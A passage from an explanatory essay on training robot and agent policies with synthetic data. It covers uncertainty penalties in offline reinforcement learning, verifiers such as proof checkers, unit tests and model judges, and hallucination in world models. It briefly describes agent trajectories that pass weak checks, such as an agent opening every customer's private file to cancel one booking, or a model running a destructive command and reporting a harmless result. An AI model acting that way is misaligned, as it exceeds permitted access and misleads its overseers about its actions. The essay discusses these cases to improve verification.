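r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here r is the predicted reward for taking action a in situation s, u is an estimate of the model's uncertainty about what happens next, and λ sets how heavily to penalize that uncertainty. MOPO trains several networks on the same recordings. Each network predicts a range of results, and u is the widest of these ranges.

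The numbers below are invented for the corridor. The model predicts a reward of 10 for going through the door and 6 for walking to the familiar charger, but its prediction for the door is much less certain.

| Choice | Predicted reward r | Uncertainty u | Score with λ = 0 | Score with λ = 1 | Score with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to tile 5 | 6 | 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Open the door | 10 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 2 |

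Without a penalty, the robot opens the door. With λ = 1 it still does, by a small margin. The choice changes when λ passes about 1.14, and with λ = 2 the robot walks to tile 5. This caution loses the robot 4 points of reward on every trip in building A and prevents a fall in building B. The recordings don't determine which value of λ is right. The builders could try several values with the real robot, but that would mean letting it open the door.

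MOReL, which Rahul Kidambi, Aravind Rajeswaran and colleagues also introduced in 2020, uses a cutoff. It compares the predictions of several networks, and if they disagree by more than a set threshold, it ends the imagined rollout and gives the policy a large fixed penalty. With a threshold of 2 and a penalty of 50, walking keeps its full score of 6 and opening the door scores −50. Ending the rollout there keeps the policy from training on what the model would have predicted beyond the door, and keeps errors from growing over later steps.

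Both methods allow new behavior. One of MOPO's tests used recordings of a simulated runner learning to run, but the researchers changed the reward so that the runner had to jump as well. The resulting policy scored higher than the best recorded trajectory. A penalty of this kind lets a policy depart from the recorded behavior when the predicted gain outweighs the estimated risk.

The penalty's reliability then depends on the estimate u. MOPO shows that a policy's penalized score is no higher than its real score if the penalty is at least as large as the harm the model's errors could do. The underdetermination argument applies to that condition too. Because u is computed from the recordings, it is the same in both buildings, even though the model may be exactly right in one and disastrously wrong in the other. It can indicate that data are missing, but not how large the model's unobserved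 errors are.

Suppose all the networks tend to predict rooms behind doors. Their predictions are confident and match, so u for the door falls from 4 to 0.5. With λ = 2, the door now scores 10 − 2 × 0.5 = 9, against 5 for walking. The robot opens the door, and the penalty fails to protect the robot in building B. Training several networks on the same recordings protects somewhat against accidents of training, but much less against an assumption they all share.

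Overestimating uncertainty causes a different failure. If someone repaints the corridor green and u for walking rises to 4, walking scores 6 − 8 = −2. Standing still scores 0, so the robot stays where it is and runs out of power, even though it could have reached its charger.

The kind of uncertainty u measures also matters. Wang and colleagues distinguish randomness in the environment from the model's own lack of knowledge. If the robot has crossed a slippery tile 1,000 times and slipped half the time, nobody can predict whether it will slip on the next crossing, but the odds are well known. A penalty based on the spread of predicted results treats that tile much like an unopened door. Disagreement between networks separates the two kinds of uncertainty better, because networks trained on plenty of data can all predict a one-half chance of slipping.

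These rules don't transfer directly to systems like DreamGen, whose policy copies generated trajectories and has no reward from which to subtract a penalty. The closest equivalent is to discard a trajectory, or cut it short, where the generator's uncertainty is high. This requires an uncertainty signal that rises when a large video model generates dynamics its training data doesn't support. Experiments are needed to determine whether such a signal exists.

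### The case for real experience

Levine takes a stronger position than the designers of these penalties, who accept the recordings as fixed and try to limit the damage. In his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*, he argues that surrogate data can't replace a robot's own experience in the real world. He counts simulation, videos of people, and recordings that people make with hand-held grippers among the surrogates.

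Levine argues that someone has to design the correspondence between a surrogate and the real robot, and that this design limits what the robot can learn. Surrogate data help where the two domains match closely enough for learning to transfer. As models become more capable, they get better at telling the domains apart, so the useful overlap shrinks. A developer can hide the differences, for instance by removing details from the images, but this weakens the model by depriving it of information. Levine therefore recommends using surrogates to supplement real data.

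Levine gave Patel a related explanation of why people get more out of simulators than robots do. A trainee pilot knows that the goal is to fly a real airplane, and pays attention to whatever will carry over. A model trained on a mixture of simulated and real data has no such goal and is optimized to perform well on both. Levine expects models to make much better use of simulation if they have first learned a great deal from real data.

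*Real2Render2Real* (2025), which proposes a way to produce robot data without simulating dynamics, independently supports the claim that simulators are flawed. It notes that many common simulators violate basic laws of mechanics, such as the conservation of energy or momentum. Modeling complex contact between objects also often takes extensive manual tuning.

Levine also disputes the assumption that real data are too expensive. In Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026), a podcast interview, he compares collecting them to building a house or a bridge, which takes money and labor but no new invention. He says his company's existing model learned almost all of a list of supposedly hard chores, including washing a frying pan, with a little specialized data and no new research. His company has bet on this approach, so he isn't a neutral judge of the cost.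 The newsletter Understanding AI reports that a data shortage has led companies to pay people to do everyday tasks in gloves or exoskeletons that make them move like robots.

The underdetermination argument gives real experience a definite advantage, because a robot in the world can open the door and get the whole missing bit from one look. But more experience of the same kind is no better than more generated data, since the thousandth trip down the corridor adds almost nothing. Levine similarly says in the podcast that some repetitive tasks have little training value after a few hours. He would rather give robots jobs they can do fairly well but that still produce occasional surprises.

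The best answer to Levine is that real experience is necessary, but how much of it has to come from the robot itself is an open question. A reader made this objection in a comment on his essay, using Levine's own example of tennis to argue that players develop most of their skill through drills and then adjust by playing strong opponents. The experiments in the previous section partly support this, especially those of Jiang and colleagues, whose policy came close to one trained on human demonstrations.

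Their tests also suggest a way around the shrinking overlap. The team used a video model to produce realistic footage of tasks already run in a simulator, which made the surrogate more like reality without taking details away from the policy. But this only addresses differences in appearance. If the simulator shows a grasp succeeding that would fail in reality, the realistic footage will contain the same error.

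Levine's own work also shows that data don't have to match the robot exactly. He and his colleagues asked 33 other labs for their robot recordings and trained one model on all of them. Labs that tested the model found that it succeeded 50% more often on average than the systems they had developed for their own robots. The recordings from other labs were real, but they were still a substitute for experience with a lab's own robot.

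These experiments don't contradict Levine's view that surrogates work best on top of real data, because their pretrained models had already learned from large amounts of it. He also told Patel that the most powerful source of synthetic experience is probably a very good learned model, which may contain more fine-grained detail than any person could program. Much of the remaining disagreement is about quantities, and his prediction about the overlap could be tested by training models of increasing size on the same mixture of real and surrogate data. If he is right, the surrogate data should help less as the models grow.

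His approach is least useful where gathering real experience is unacceptable, as with car crashes. For those cases, developers have to use rare accident records, staged tests and generated trajectories, even though the recordings contain the least information about such events.

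## The case for checking: keep only trajectories that pass an outside test

A developer can sometimes test a generated example of a behavior even when nobody has recorded that behavior. Advocates of checking argue that a trajectory's origin doesn't matter if a reliable test confirms it. The generator then only has to be right occasionally, because a wrong trajectory that fails the test wastes some computing but is never used to train the policy.

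### Generate, test, discard, train

The method is a loop:

1. A generator produces many trajectories for a task.
2. A verifier tests each of them.
3. The developer discards the ones that fail.
4. The policy trains on the ones that pass.

Often the policy is also the generator, so each round of training can improve the next round's trajectories. Pham and colleagues ran such a loop in their robot-arm study, with a pass mark in a simulator. Repeating the loop can also build up a verifier's bias, which *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyzes mathematically.

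Board games produced the best-known early successes. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon in the early 1990s by playing against itself. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from 4.9 million games against itself over three days, without any human games. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero generated every move it trained on, but the rules of Go determined who had won, so no loss could be wrongly labeled a win. It learned from its lost games too, which means a test can be used to label trajectories instead of discarding them.

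Proofs can go through the same loop. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, the situation is what remains to be proved, the action is a proof step, and Lean works out what is left afterward. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes how the developers of GPT-f, an early proof-writing language model, repeatedly retrained it on its own verified proofs. GPT-f reached roughly 57% on the main library of Metamath, another proof language, compared with 21% for the previous best system. It also searched through possible steps, so the gain can't be attributed to retraining alone.

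By 2026, AI systems were producing checked proofs too long for anyone to read in full. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of agents running the company's Claude model took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, in 13 million lines of Lean. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Agents directed by Axiom's staff wrote the checked version in 24 days, and the work exposed 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that the team had to resolve. Neither project was meant to produce training data, but a developer could train on the verified steps with little worry about their correctness.

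### How independent is the verifier?

Most verifiers are less dependable than Lean. The table ranks them roughly by how far the sources of their mistakes lie from the generator.

| Verifier | Example | Where its mistakes come from |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or exact game rules | Lean, or the rules of Go | A bug, or a wrong statement of the goal |
| Executed code | A script that inspects a database after an agent has changed it | Errors and gaps in the script |
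| Physics simulator | Replaying a generated robot motion to see if the task succeeds | Simplified physics |
| Real trial | A robot attempting a grasp | Faulty sensors, or luck |
| A different model | A language model from another company | Training data and habits that the two models share |
| A model trained on the generator's data | A classifier that learned from the same recordings | The same gaps in the recordings |
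| The generator itself | A language model grading its own transcript | The beliefs that produced the transcript |

Proof checkers, executed code, simulators and real trials all use information from outside the generator. The table orders them by how exact and repeatable their results are. For a robot, a real trial is better evidence than a simulation, because a simulator can get friction wrong, but a trial may succeed by luck or break something when it fails. Trials are also slow. In 2015, Lerrel Pinto and Abhinav Gupta had a robot teach itself to grasp, using force readings from its gripper to label each attempt, and 50,000 attempts took 700 hours.

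The independence of a code check depends on who wrote the code as well as on what runs it. *Agent-World* (2026), a training system from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, contains 1,978 software environments with databases and working tools. For many tasks, a script checks an agent's final answer or the state of the database. The computer reliably determines what the agent's tool calls did, but one language model wrote the tasks, the reference solutions and the checking scripts, so the same misunderstanding could appear in all three. A coding agent wrote both the tools and their tests, and the team kept a tool if it passed more than half of its tests.

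In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) had one model write programming problems, solutions and unit tests (short programs that compare a solution's output with the expected output). Human experts then reviewed 300 examples that used the simplest kind of test in the study. They judged only 21% of the tests correct and complete, while another 53.6% were correct but missed cases. The model's tests and the experts' tests barely agreed on which solutions were right, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Tests by junior and senior experts agreed at 0.77. Of the solutions that failed the model's tests, 49% passed the junior experts' tests. Every test had been run correctly, so the errors came from how the tests were written.

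### When the verifier is another model

Models make many of the same mistakes, so using a different model as the judge doesn't guarantee an independent check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same wrong answer, which especially favors models from the judge's own company.

Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used language models to decide which of two responses was better. They estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

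n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Their main panel had ten judges (five small open models, each with two styles of prompt) and a correlation of 0.206. That gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5 judges.

Developers need judges that are accurate and that make different errors. More capable judges were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges, and they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. Adding small models therefore added more independent evidence, but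 a majority vote of the three leading models was still slightly more accurate than a mixed panel of eleven (93.3% against 91.5%).

CEDGE, the diffusion generator by Yang and colleagues from the previous section, has an even less independent filter. The two classifiers that steer the generator also filter its output, and the team then keeps the trajectories with the highest predicted reward. The generator was trained on a million recorded steps from the source environment, and the classifiers were trained on those same steps plus 5,000 from the target. Those 5,000 steps are outside evidence, but if the classifiers wrongly classify an impossible landing as normal, they can steer the generator toward it and then fail to filter it out.

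CEDGE still worked well in most tests. On two simulated robots with altered gravity or friction, adding its filtered trajectories to the target recordings improved the policy in 15 of 16 cases. But with gravity halved, the policy for a running robot called HalfCheetah scored only 2.5, on a scale where an expert scores 100. A policy trained only on the source recordings scored 45. The target recordings alone gave 1.5, so they may have been too poor to train the classifiers or the policy well. Because the filter ranks trajectories and keeps the best, it can pass bad ones when all of them are bad. The team could see the failure only by running the policy in the target environment.

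A generator that checks its own work can catch slips, such as a total that doesn't match the numbers above it, but it can't easily catch errors in what it has learned. If a language model has wrongly learned that a command deletes only temporary files when it deletes everything, the model may write the command into a transcript, invent a harmless reply and approve both.

### What a filter does to the data

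An example shows how much a verifier's independence matters. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 trajectories, of which 20% are right. An independent verifier that passes 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones keeps 180 right trajectories and 40 wrong ones. A verifier that shares the generator's blind spots and passes 50% of the wrong ones keeps 400 wrong trajectories.

| | Independent verifier | Shared blind spots |
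|---|---|---|
| Right trajectories that pass | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Wrong trajectories that pass | 40 of 800 | 400 of 800 |
| Total kept | 220 | 580 |
| Share of kept data that is right | 82% | 31% |

The worse verifier passes 58% of the trajectories and the better one passes 22%. A developer who sees only the pass rates could easily mistake the higher one for an improvement in the generator.

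In general, the share of kept data that is right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share that was right before filtering, t is the pass rate for right trajectories, and f is the pass rate for wrong ones. The result depends heavily on p. With the independent verifier's pass rates, a generator that is right 90% of the time yields data that are 99% right. If it is right only 1% of the time, 9 right trajectories and about 50 wrong ones pass, so just 15% of the kept data are right. The same verifier can therefore be good enough for behavior close to the recordings and useless for behavior far from them. Lean avoids this problem because its f is practically zero, so even a prover that almost always fails can produce clean data.

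Differences in p may also explain why unchecked data worked well for Ye and colleagues, while trajectories that had failed a replay did so much harm in the tests by Jiang and colleagues. The arm motions in Ye and colleagues' data stayed close to human demonstrations, and most were probably usable.

Developers can measure t and f by having people audit a sample. *VisionFoundry* (2026) reports an audit of 140 generated training examples for models that interpret images. The filter passed 3.2% of the wrong examples and rejected 9.2% of the right ones, close to the rates for the independent verifier above. Of the 100 examples it kept, 99 were right, but 78% of the original 140 were already right before filtering. If the generator had been right only 20% of the time, a filter with the same error rates would have produced data that was about 88% right. The 3.2% is a rough estimate, since it comes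 from one mistake among 31 wrong examples.

A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two independent verifiers that each pass 90% of right trajectories and 5% of wrong ones would together pass 162 right trajectories and 2 wrong ones, raising the share that is right from 82% to 99%. If the second makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the share stays at 82%.

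### Limits of checking, and the replies

Even a perfect verifier confirms only what it tests. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of a badly stated goal, a short line of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but allows zero as a value. This makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean would reject any proof of it. A statement that is accidentally easier than the intended one is more dangerous for training, because a correct proof of it will pass. A check can also cover only part of the work. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 mathematical results in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

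The reply is to check the goal separately. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library for Lean. This is harder when the library lacks the necessary definitions. According to Xena, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

Self-play has a similar weakness, because exact rules can determine the winner only of games that are played. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned mainly from self-play. The games KataGo learned from all had correct results, but they had not prepared it for this opponent's unusual strategy.

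Filtering also favors easy cases. When Gureja and colleagues required solutions to pass two tests instead of one, the model they trained solved 3 percentage points more problems on its first try. Requiring three or four tests made the model worse and removed a disproportionate share of the hard problems. In a separate comparison, training on a harder mix of problems beat training on an easier one by 6 points, although the team had relaxed the tests to get enough hard examples.

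*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) shows that stricter filtering can make the trained model worse, even when the verifier makes no mistakes. In the paper's mathematical setup, the verifier accepts a generated answer if it lies within a distance δ of the truth. A smaller δ makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them. When training updates only part of the model, the final error can fall and then rise as δ shrinks. If the generator's errors are large compared with the random variation in its answers, the filter also tends to keep examples that the generator already handles well. For example, if a generator is accurate for light boxes and badly wrong for heavy ones, most of the trajectories that pass would involve light boxes, and the policy would get little practice with heavy ones.

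Defenders of checking can answer that developers should work harder on the difficult cases. *Agent-World* keeps a task only if an agent solves it at least twice in five tries, so a task that the agent solves 10% of the time has an 8% chance of surviving. But the team also deliberately makes tasks harder, and a strong model solved most of the finished ones only once in ten attempts. In *Compile to Compress* (2026), a prover revises a failed proof until the proof passes or the prover runs out of attempts. Successful repairs become training data, which gives hard problems more chances to contribute.

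Better tests help too. Gureja and colleagues gained 3 points by asking the model for tests of unusual inputs and neglected parts of a solution, and another point by asking for tests that at least one candidate solution would fail. With these richer tests, accepting solutions that passed 70% of them worked better than requiring solutions to pass all of them, but with the simplest tests the same threshold made the trained model slightly worse. Having three models write the tests instead of one helped in C++ and Java but not in Python or JavaScript.

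A trajectory can reach its goal in a bad way. Suppose an agent has to cancel one booking and opens every customer's private file while looking for it. A script that inspects only the final database will pass the trajectory, and a policy that copies it will learn to open the files. A proof checker doesn't have this problem because it checks every step. The developer of a software agent can check the steps too, for instance by logging each tool call and rejecting any trajectory that opens unrelated files. But somebody has to think of each rule beforehand, and an agent can go wrong in ways the rules don't cover.

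Many behaviors have no exact test. No script can determine whether an assistant was tactful or asked for permission at the right moment, and confirming that a physical action was safe is difficult for other reasons. Developers often write a list of criteria and have a model apply it, as the *Agent-World* team does for some of its tasks. Changing the type of judge may not remove errors that the judges share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of model that scores work against written criteria, and the language models repeated nearly all of the other model's confident errors.

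The defenders' most general reply is that an imperfect check is better than none. Gureja and colleagues tested this with two solutions to each problem, one that passed most of its tests and one that failed nearly all of them. Training on the first group gave results 3 points better than training on the second. But they also cite an earlier study by Guha and colleagues in which filtering with model-written tests brought no improvement over unfiltered data, so the benefit depends on how good the tests are.

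For behaviors that only a model can judge, Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. This lets a developer estimate f instead of assuming it is low. The method works only if people can recognize a wrong trajectory and the examples they label resemble what the generator later produces.

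## Does a world model know what happens where no one has acted?

A weak verifier yields clean data only if most of what the generator produces is already correct. The quality of the data therefore depends heavily on how well world models predict the results of actions that nobody recorded. Checking such a prediction requires returning to the same moment and trying a different action, which is usually impossible with a real car or robot but possible in a simulator.

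*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) presents MMBench2, a dataset built for this purpose. It contains 65,600 trajectories, or 427 hours of video, from 210 simulated tasks such as walking, moving objects, navigating mazes and playing arcade games. The recordings show skilled policies, distorted versions of those policies, random actions, no actions, and people playing with a keyboard. The dataset includes every action and reward, and each task comes with a simulator, so a researcher can run an action that the recordings lack and see what happens.

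The team held out ten tasks and trained a 350-million-parameter world model on the other 200. The model closely follows the design of Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent. The 20 largest tasks supply 26% of the training frames, while the 20 smallest supply only 0.7%.

### Three kinds of hallucination

The model's encoder compresses each frame into a set of numbers, its dynamics network predicts the next set from the earlier ones and the action, and its decoder turns the predicted set back into a picture. Hansen and Wang describe three ways this process can go wrong.

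The model can get the scene wrong before it predicts anything. Given a maze with a new layout, it may put the player and the goal in the right places but reproduce the walls of a maze from its training data. Every prediction then starts from the wrong maze.

A world model can also ignore the action and predict a plausible future that is nearly the same whatever the agent does. To detect this, the team shuffled the actions among examples and measured how much the prediction error grew. If it grew by less than 10%, they counted the actions as ignored. This fault could badly mislead a policy that practices inside the model, because if the model predicts that a cup ends up on the shelf whatever the gripper does, every action earns the reward.

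Finally, the model can generate an impossible event. In Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a player scores. The team found such events most often in situations with few recordings.

### Warning signals

The penalties that offline reinforcement learning uses need a signal that rises when a model's predictions become unreliable. Hansen and Wang tested three signals that require no labels and no extra training:

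1. They decode a prediction into a picture and encode the picture again. With ẑ for the prediction, D for the decoder and E for the encoder, the signal is the size of the change, ‖ẑ − E(D(ẑ))‖. A picture unlike those in the training data tends to come back changed.
2. The dynamics network starts each prediction from random noise and refines it in several steps. The signal is how much the prediction still moves during the later steps.
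3. They repeat the prediction from different random noise and measure how much the results differ.

Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals even when the predictions are good, so the team divided each signal by the amount of motion.

On 9,000 held-out sequences from the 200 training tasks, each signal correlated at about 0.8 with prediction error. The team also tested how well the signals identify tasks where the model fails. Each score in the table below is the chance that a task where the model fails ranks above one where it doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

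| Measure | Ignored actions | Failed rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Change after re-encoding | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Movement during refinement | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Difference between repeats | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Motion in the scene alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Distance from the nearest training examples | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The amount of motion predicts failed rollouts almost as well as the signals do, so that column is weaker evidence for the signals. A rollout counts as failed if its frames match the real ones no better than the last known frame, repeated. In a nearly still scene, a repeated frame is hard to beat, and the signals are also larger because they are divided by the small amount of motion. Stillness may therefore explain part of the agreement between the signals and the failures, and part of the 0.8 correlation. The signals have a clearer advantage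 over motion at detecting ignored actions.

The re-encoding signal rose in new environments, averaging 3.9 on the ten unseen tasks and 1.3 on ten familiar ones. But the corridor robot's builders could not learn from any of the three signals what is behind the unopened door.

### Is coverage the cause?

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is "inherently a data coverage issue." Their signals can't establish this, because they measure the model's behavior, not the data. Of the two measures in the table that do describe the data, distance from the training examples predicts failure moderately well, and the number of frames barely beats guessing. The team also mapped four tasks and found the re-encoding signal highest in places that rarely appear in the recordings. This is only a correlation, since those places may also contain harder events, such as hitting a wall.

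The experiments in which the team changed the data are better evidence. In one, they continued training the model but sampled every task equally instead of every frame, which gave the small tasks much more weight. They measured picture quality in decibels, where a gain of 10 means a tenth of the squared error. Rollouts improved by 0.42 decibels when the team used balanced sampling for only the encoder and decoder, and by 0.88 when they also used it for the dynamics network, with the same amount of training. Adding it for the dynamics network also accounted for nearly all of the improvement in how strongly predictions depended on the action.

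Both cases used the same recordings and network design, so the sampling must have caused the difference. But this experiment changed how often the model trained on rare material, without adding new situations.

In another experiment, the team collected 50 new trajectories for each of the ten unseen tasks in several ways and fine-tuned the model on each set. A planner then used the model to choose actions in the real simulators, and the team scored its performance from 0 to 1. Random actions without any model scored 0.118.

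| New data for the unseen tasks | Rollout quality, compared with repeating the last frame | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 decibels | 0.276 |
| No actions | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen with the warning signal | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Skilled policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.0 | 0.390 |

The team used the world model to predict how several plans would play out, then took the plan with the strongest warning (the highest re-encoding signal) and ran it in the simulator. This gathers data where the model is probably wrong, without needing a skilled player. With this data, the planner reached about 90% of the score it got with skilled or human data.

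Training on fifty trajectories without actions greatly improved the model's pictures, but the planner's score fell from 0.276 with no new data to 0.163. The model had learned what the new environments look like without learning what actions do there. The re-encoding signal did not reveal this problem, because it fell from 3.8 to 1.5 instead of rising.

The strongest evidence for coverage comes from testing the fine-tuned models separately on skilled behavior and human play. The model trained on skilled behavior predicted skilled behavior better (2.6 decibels against 2.2), and the model trained on human play predicted human play much better (5.6 against 3.0). If one dataset were simply better, its model should have done better on both tests.

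The planner's scores are less certain because each is based on three episodes per task, so small gaps in the table mean little. On the ten familiar tasks, for example, the model trained on all the data scored 0.308, below the 0.384 of the model trained on human play alone.

Poor coverage is a cause of hallucination in these simulators, but the study doesn't show that it is the only one. Hansen and Wang did not vary the model's size or design, so a larger model trained on the same recordings might hallucinate less. They also say their findings may not apply to models with billions of parameters or to real robots.

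### Driving models that have only seen good driving

Recordings of competent drivers have a more specific gap, because the drivers choose their actions to suit the situation. They change lanes when the next lane is clear, so a model can learn that a lane change leads to a clear lane. If a user then asks the model to show a swerve into a barrier, it may predict an open road.

*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in driving models trained only on real recordings. When given a dangerous path, an earlier model called Vista failed to follow the steering and generated a safe outcome. A policy trained on such clips would learn that swerving off the road does no harm.

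Competent driving can also make a safe action look dangerous. Qu and colleagues note that people brake hard when they are in danger, so a network trained to predict collisions from recordings may learn that braking makes them more likely. They penalize their own network during training whenever it predicts a higher risk for a plan with harder braking. This corrects the error, but with a rule that the engineers supplied. The rule can also be wrong, since braking hard when another car is following closely can cause a rear-end collision. In a second simulator, where other cars replayed recorded routes and didn't react, the team turned the rule off for the later stage of training.

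Competent driving lacks examples of different actions in similar situations, and bad driving supplies them. Yang and colleagues added 88,000 clips from the driving simulator CARLA to the training data of their model, ReSim. About half show bad driving. In those clips, a competent program drives for one second, then another takes over and swerves, forces its way into another lane, or disables the brakes and accelerates into the car ahead. The bad driving makes up only about 1% of ReSim's 4.2 million clips. Most of the rest are web videos of real roads, and the model started as a pretrained video generator.

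The team tested ReSim on 540 scenes from a dataset it had not trained on. They gave it the real driver's path, and a separate network estimated the car's path from the generated video. The average error was 1.18 without the simulator clips and 0.86 with them. The network had an error of 0.58 on real video, so the clips removed about half of the error above that level.

All of those test paths came from good driving. Only 85,000 of the real clips came with an exact path, so the simulator clips roughly doubled the number of examples from which the model could learn to follow one. The gain may come more from these extra examples than from the crashes. Training another version on only the good half of the simulator clips would have helped separate the two effects.

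The evidence for bad driving is human preference. Fifteen people gave 600 answers comparing videos from Vista, ReSim and a version of ReSim without the simulator clips. ReSim won the most votes for realism and for following the path. People can see whether a car leaves the road when instructed to, so the result is good evidence that ReSim follows dangerous instructions better. It is weak evidence that the resulting crash is predicted correctly, because the judges had no recording of the same car taking the same path. ReSim also still made mistakes, such as showing a car crossing a parapet.

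SAFER, by Qu and colleagues, used far more failures. Its original simulator corpus contains 30,566 collisions, many of them from 13 drivers whose training the team had stopped early. These drivers had 28,629 collisions in about ten million steps of driving, 17 times as many as the expert program had in the same number of steps. The team also recorded what the expert would have done at every step, so the data include both the results of mistakes and their corrections. Comparing actions in this corpus correctly favors braking. When the expert would have braked for a hazard, collisions were about half as common if the car braked as if it did not.

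SAFER's small world model, with 15.5 million parameters, predicts 1.6 seconds ahead from a map-like view of the road instead of video. When the team replayed recorded collisions, the model gave a collision probability above 50% in 95% to 97% of them during the last second before impact. It gave no false alarms at 4,500 moments of ordinary driving. But the replayed collisions came from its training data, so this test doesn't show how it handles new situations.

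But the finished system had 68 collisions while driving, and the model gave such a warning before only 4% of those with vehicles and 5% of those with pedestrians. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the system avoids plans that the model predicts will end in a crash, so the crashes that remain are mostly those the model failed to predict. Even so, a model can recognize nearly every crash in its training data and still miss most of the crashes of the policy that relies on it.

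Other results from SAFER fit the coverage explanation. The team let the system practice in four simulated towns and updated the model with what happened. Its driving score rose in those towns, but not in two towns absent from all of its training data. The team then added 6.5 million steps, many of them with pedestrians stepping into the road, because the original data covered such encounters least. Pedestrian collisions fell from 8.8 to 5.5 per 100 kilometers. Collisions with vehicles also fell, and the car got stuck more often, so some of the improvement may come from more data or greater caution. None of the main comparisons removes the staged failures from the training data, so they don't show how much those failures contributed.

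### Motion without forces

A model may have a more specific weakness than thin coverage. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* that long imagined rollouts continue the motion but lose the forces and contacts that produce it. A kinematic description of a walking figure gives its positions and speeds over time, while a dynamic one also accounts for mass, friction and the push of the ground against its feet.

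The team tested DreamerV3, a predecessor of Dreamer 4, on a two-dimensional walking figure in a simulator. The model received measurements of the body instead of video. At each step, the team compared the imagined state with the state that would follow if the body simply kept its current velocity:

E = (1/T) Σ ‖x̂ₜ₊₁ − k(x̂ₜ)‖²

Here x̂ₜ is the imagined height and vertical speed of the body at step t, k(x̂ₜ) is the constant-velocity continuation, and T is the number of steps. A rollout that only continued the existing motion would have E = 0. In real walking, each footfall pushes the body off that course, and a slippery floor changes the push. If the model reproduces these forces, E should therefore change with friction.

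The team varied friction from 0.1 to 1.7 times its normal value. In the simulator, cutting friction to a tenth raised E by about two thirds over 64 steps, or 1.6 seconds. In the imagined rollouts, changing friction had no detectable effect on E in any of three separately trained models. The simulator also produced sharp spikes at footfalls, while the imagined rollouts had a brief disturbance at the start and then continued smoothly.

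Those three models had trained only at normal friction, which could explain the result. Schäfer and colleagues therefore trained another model on the full range of friction, including slippery floors, but its rollouts still showed the same motion on every floor. If this result holds up, covering the range of friction in the training data is not enough to make a model's rollouts reflect it.

A simpler explanation is that the model saw too little to infer the friction. Before each rollout it received only five observations, covering an eighth of a second, which is less than one cycle of the figure's walk. If the foot has not slipped yet, those observations may contain no information about friction, and even a perfect model would have to guess. The statistics are also weaker in this control. The simulator responded to friction and the model showed no detectable response, but the difference between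 the two could be due to chance.

This is suggestive evidence from one family of models and one simple figure, with 20 rollouts at each level of friction. The word "kinematic" also fits the results loosely. At 64 steps, E was about 30 times as large in the imagined rollouts as in the simulator, so the model was not just continuing the motion at a steady speed. The team showed that the model's errors did not depend on friction. They suggest giving the model longer openings or the friction value itself, which would show whether it lacks the physics or only the information. The same test on a large video model would be more relevant to systems like DreamGen.

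### What video pretraining adds

Hansen and Wang trained their model from scratch, so its failures don't refute the argument that generators bring knowledge from internet video. But they tested one part of that argument by comparing their encoder and decoder with four that other developers had trained on far larger collections of images or video. On the ten unseen tasks, theirs reproduced frames at 17.3 decibels. The best of the others, from the video generator Wan 2.1, reached 36.6, with about 85 times less squared error. On familiar tasks, theirs was slightly better, at 38.3 against 36.5.

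Misreading the scene was also the largest problem in the unseen environments. When the team fine-tuned only the dynamics network on random actions, the rollouts were still 11.3 decibels worse than a repeated frame. When the team also fine-tuned the encoder and decoder, the rollouts were 2.7 decibels better than a repeated frame. A pretrained encoder could therefore prevent much of this failure. The team did not train a dynamics network on top of one, so we don't know whether it would also improve predictions of what actions do.

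Video models handle new appearances best. ReSim produced more realistic video than Vista on nuScenes, a set of driving recordings that only Vista had trained on. DreamGen's robot also worked in new rooms, although photographs of those rooms helped.

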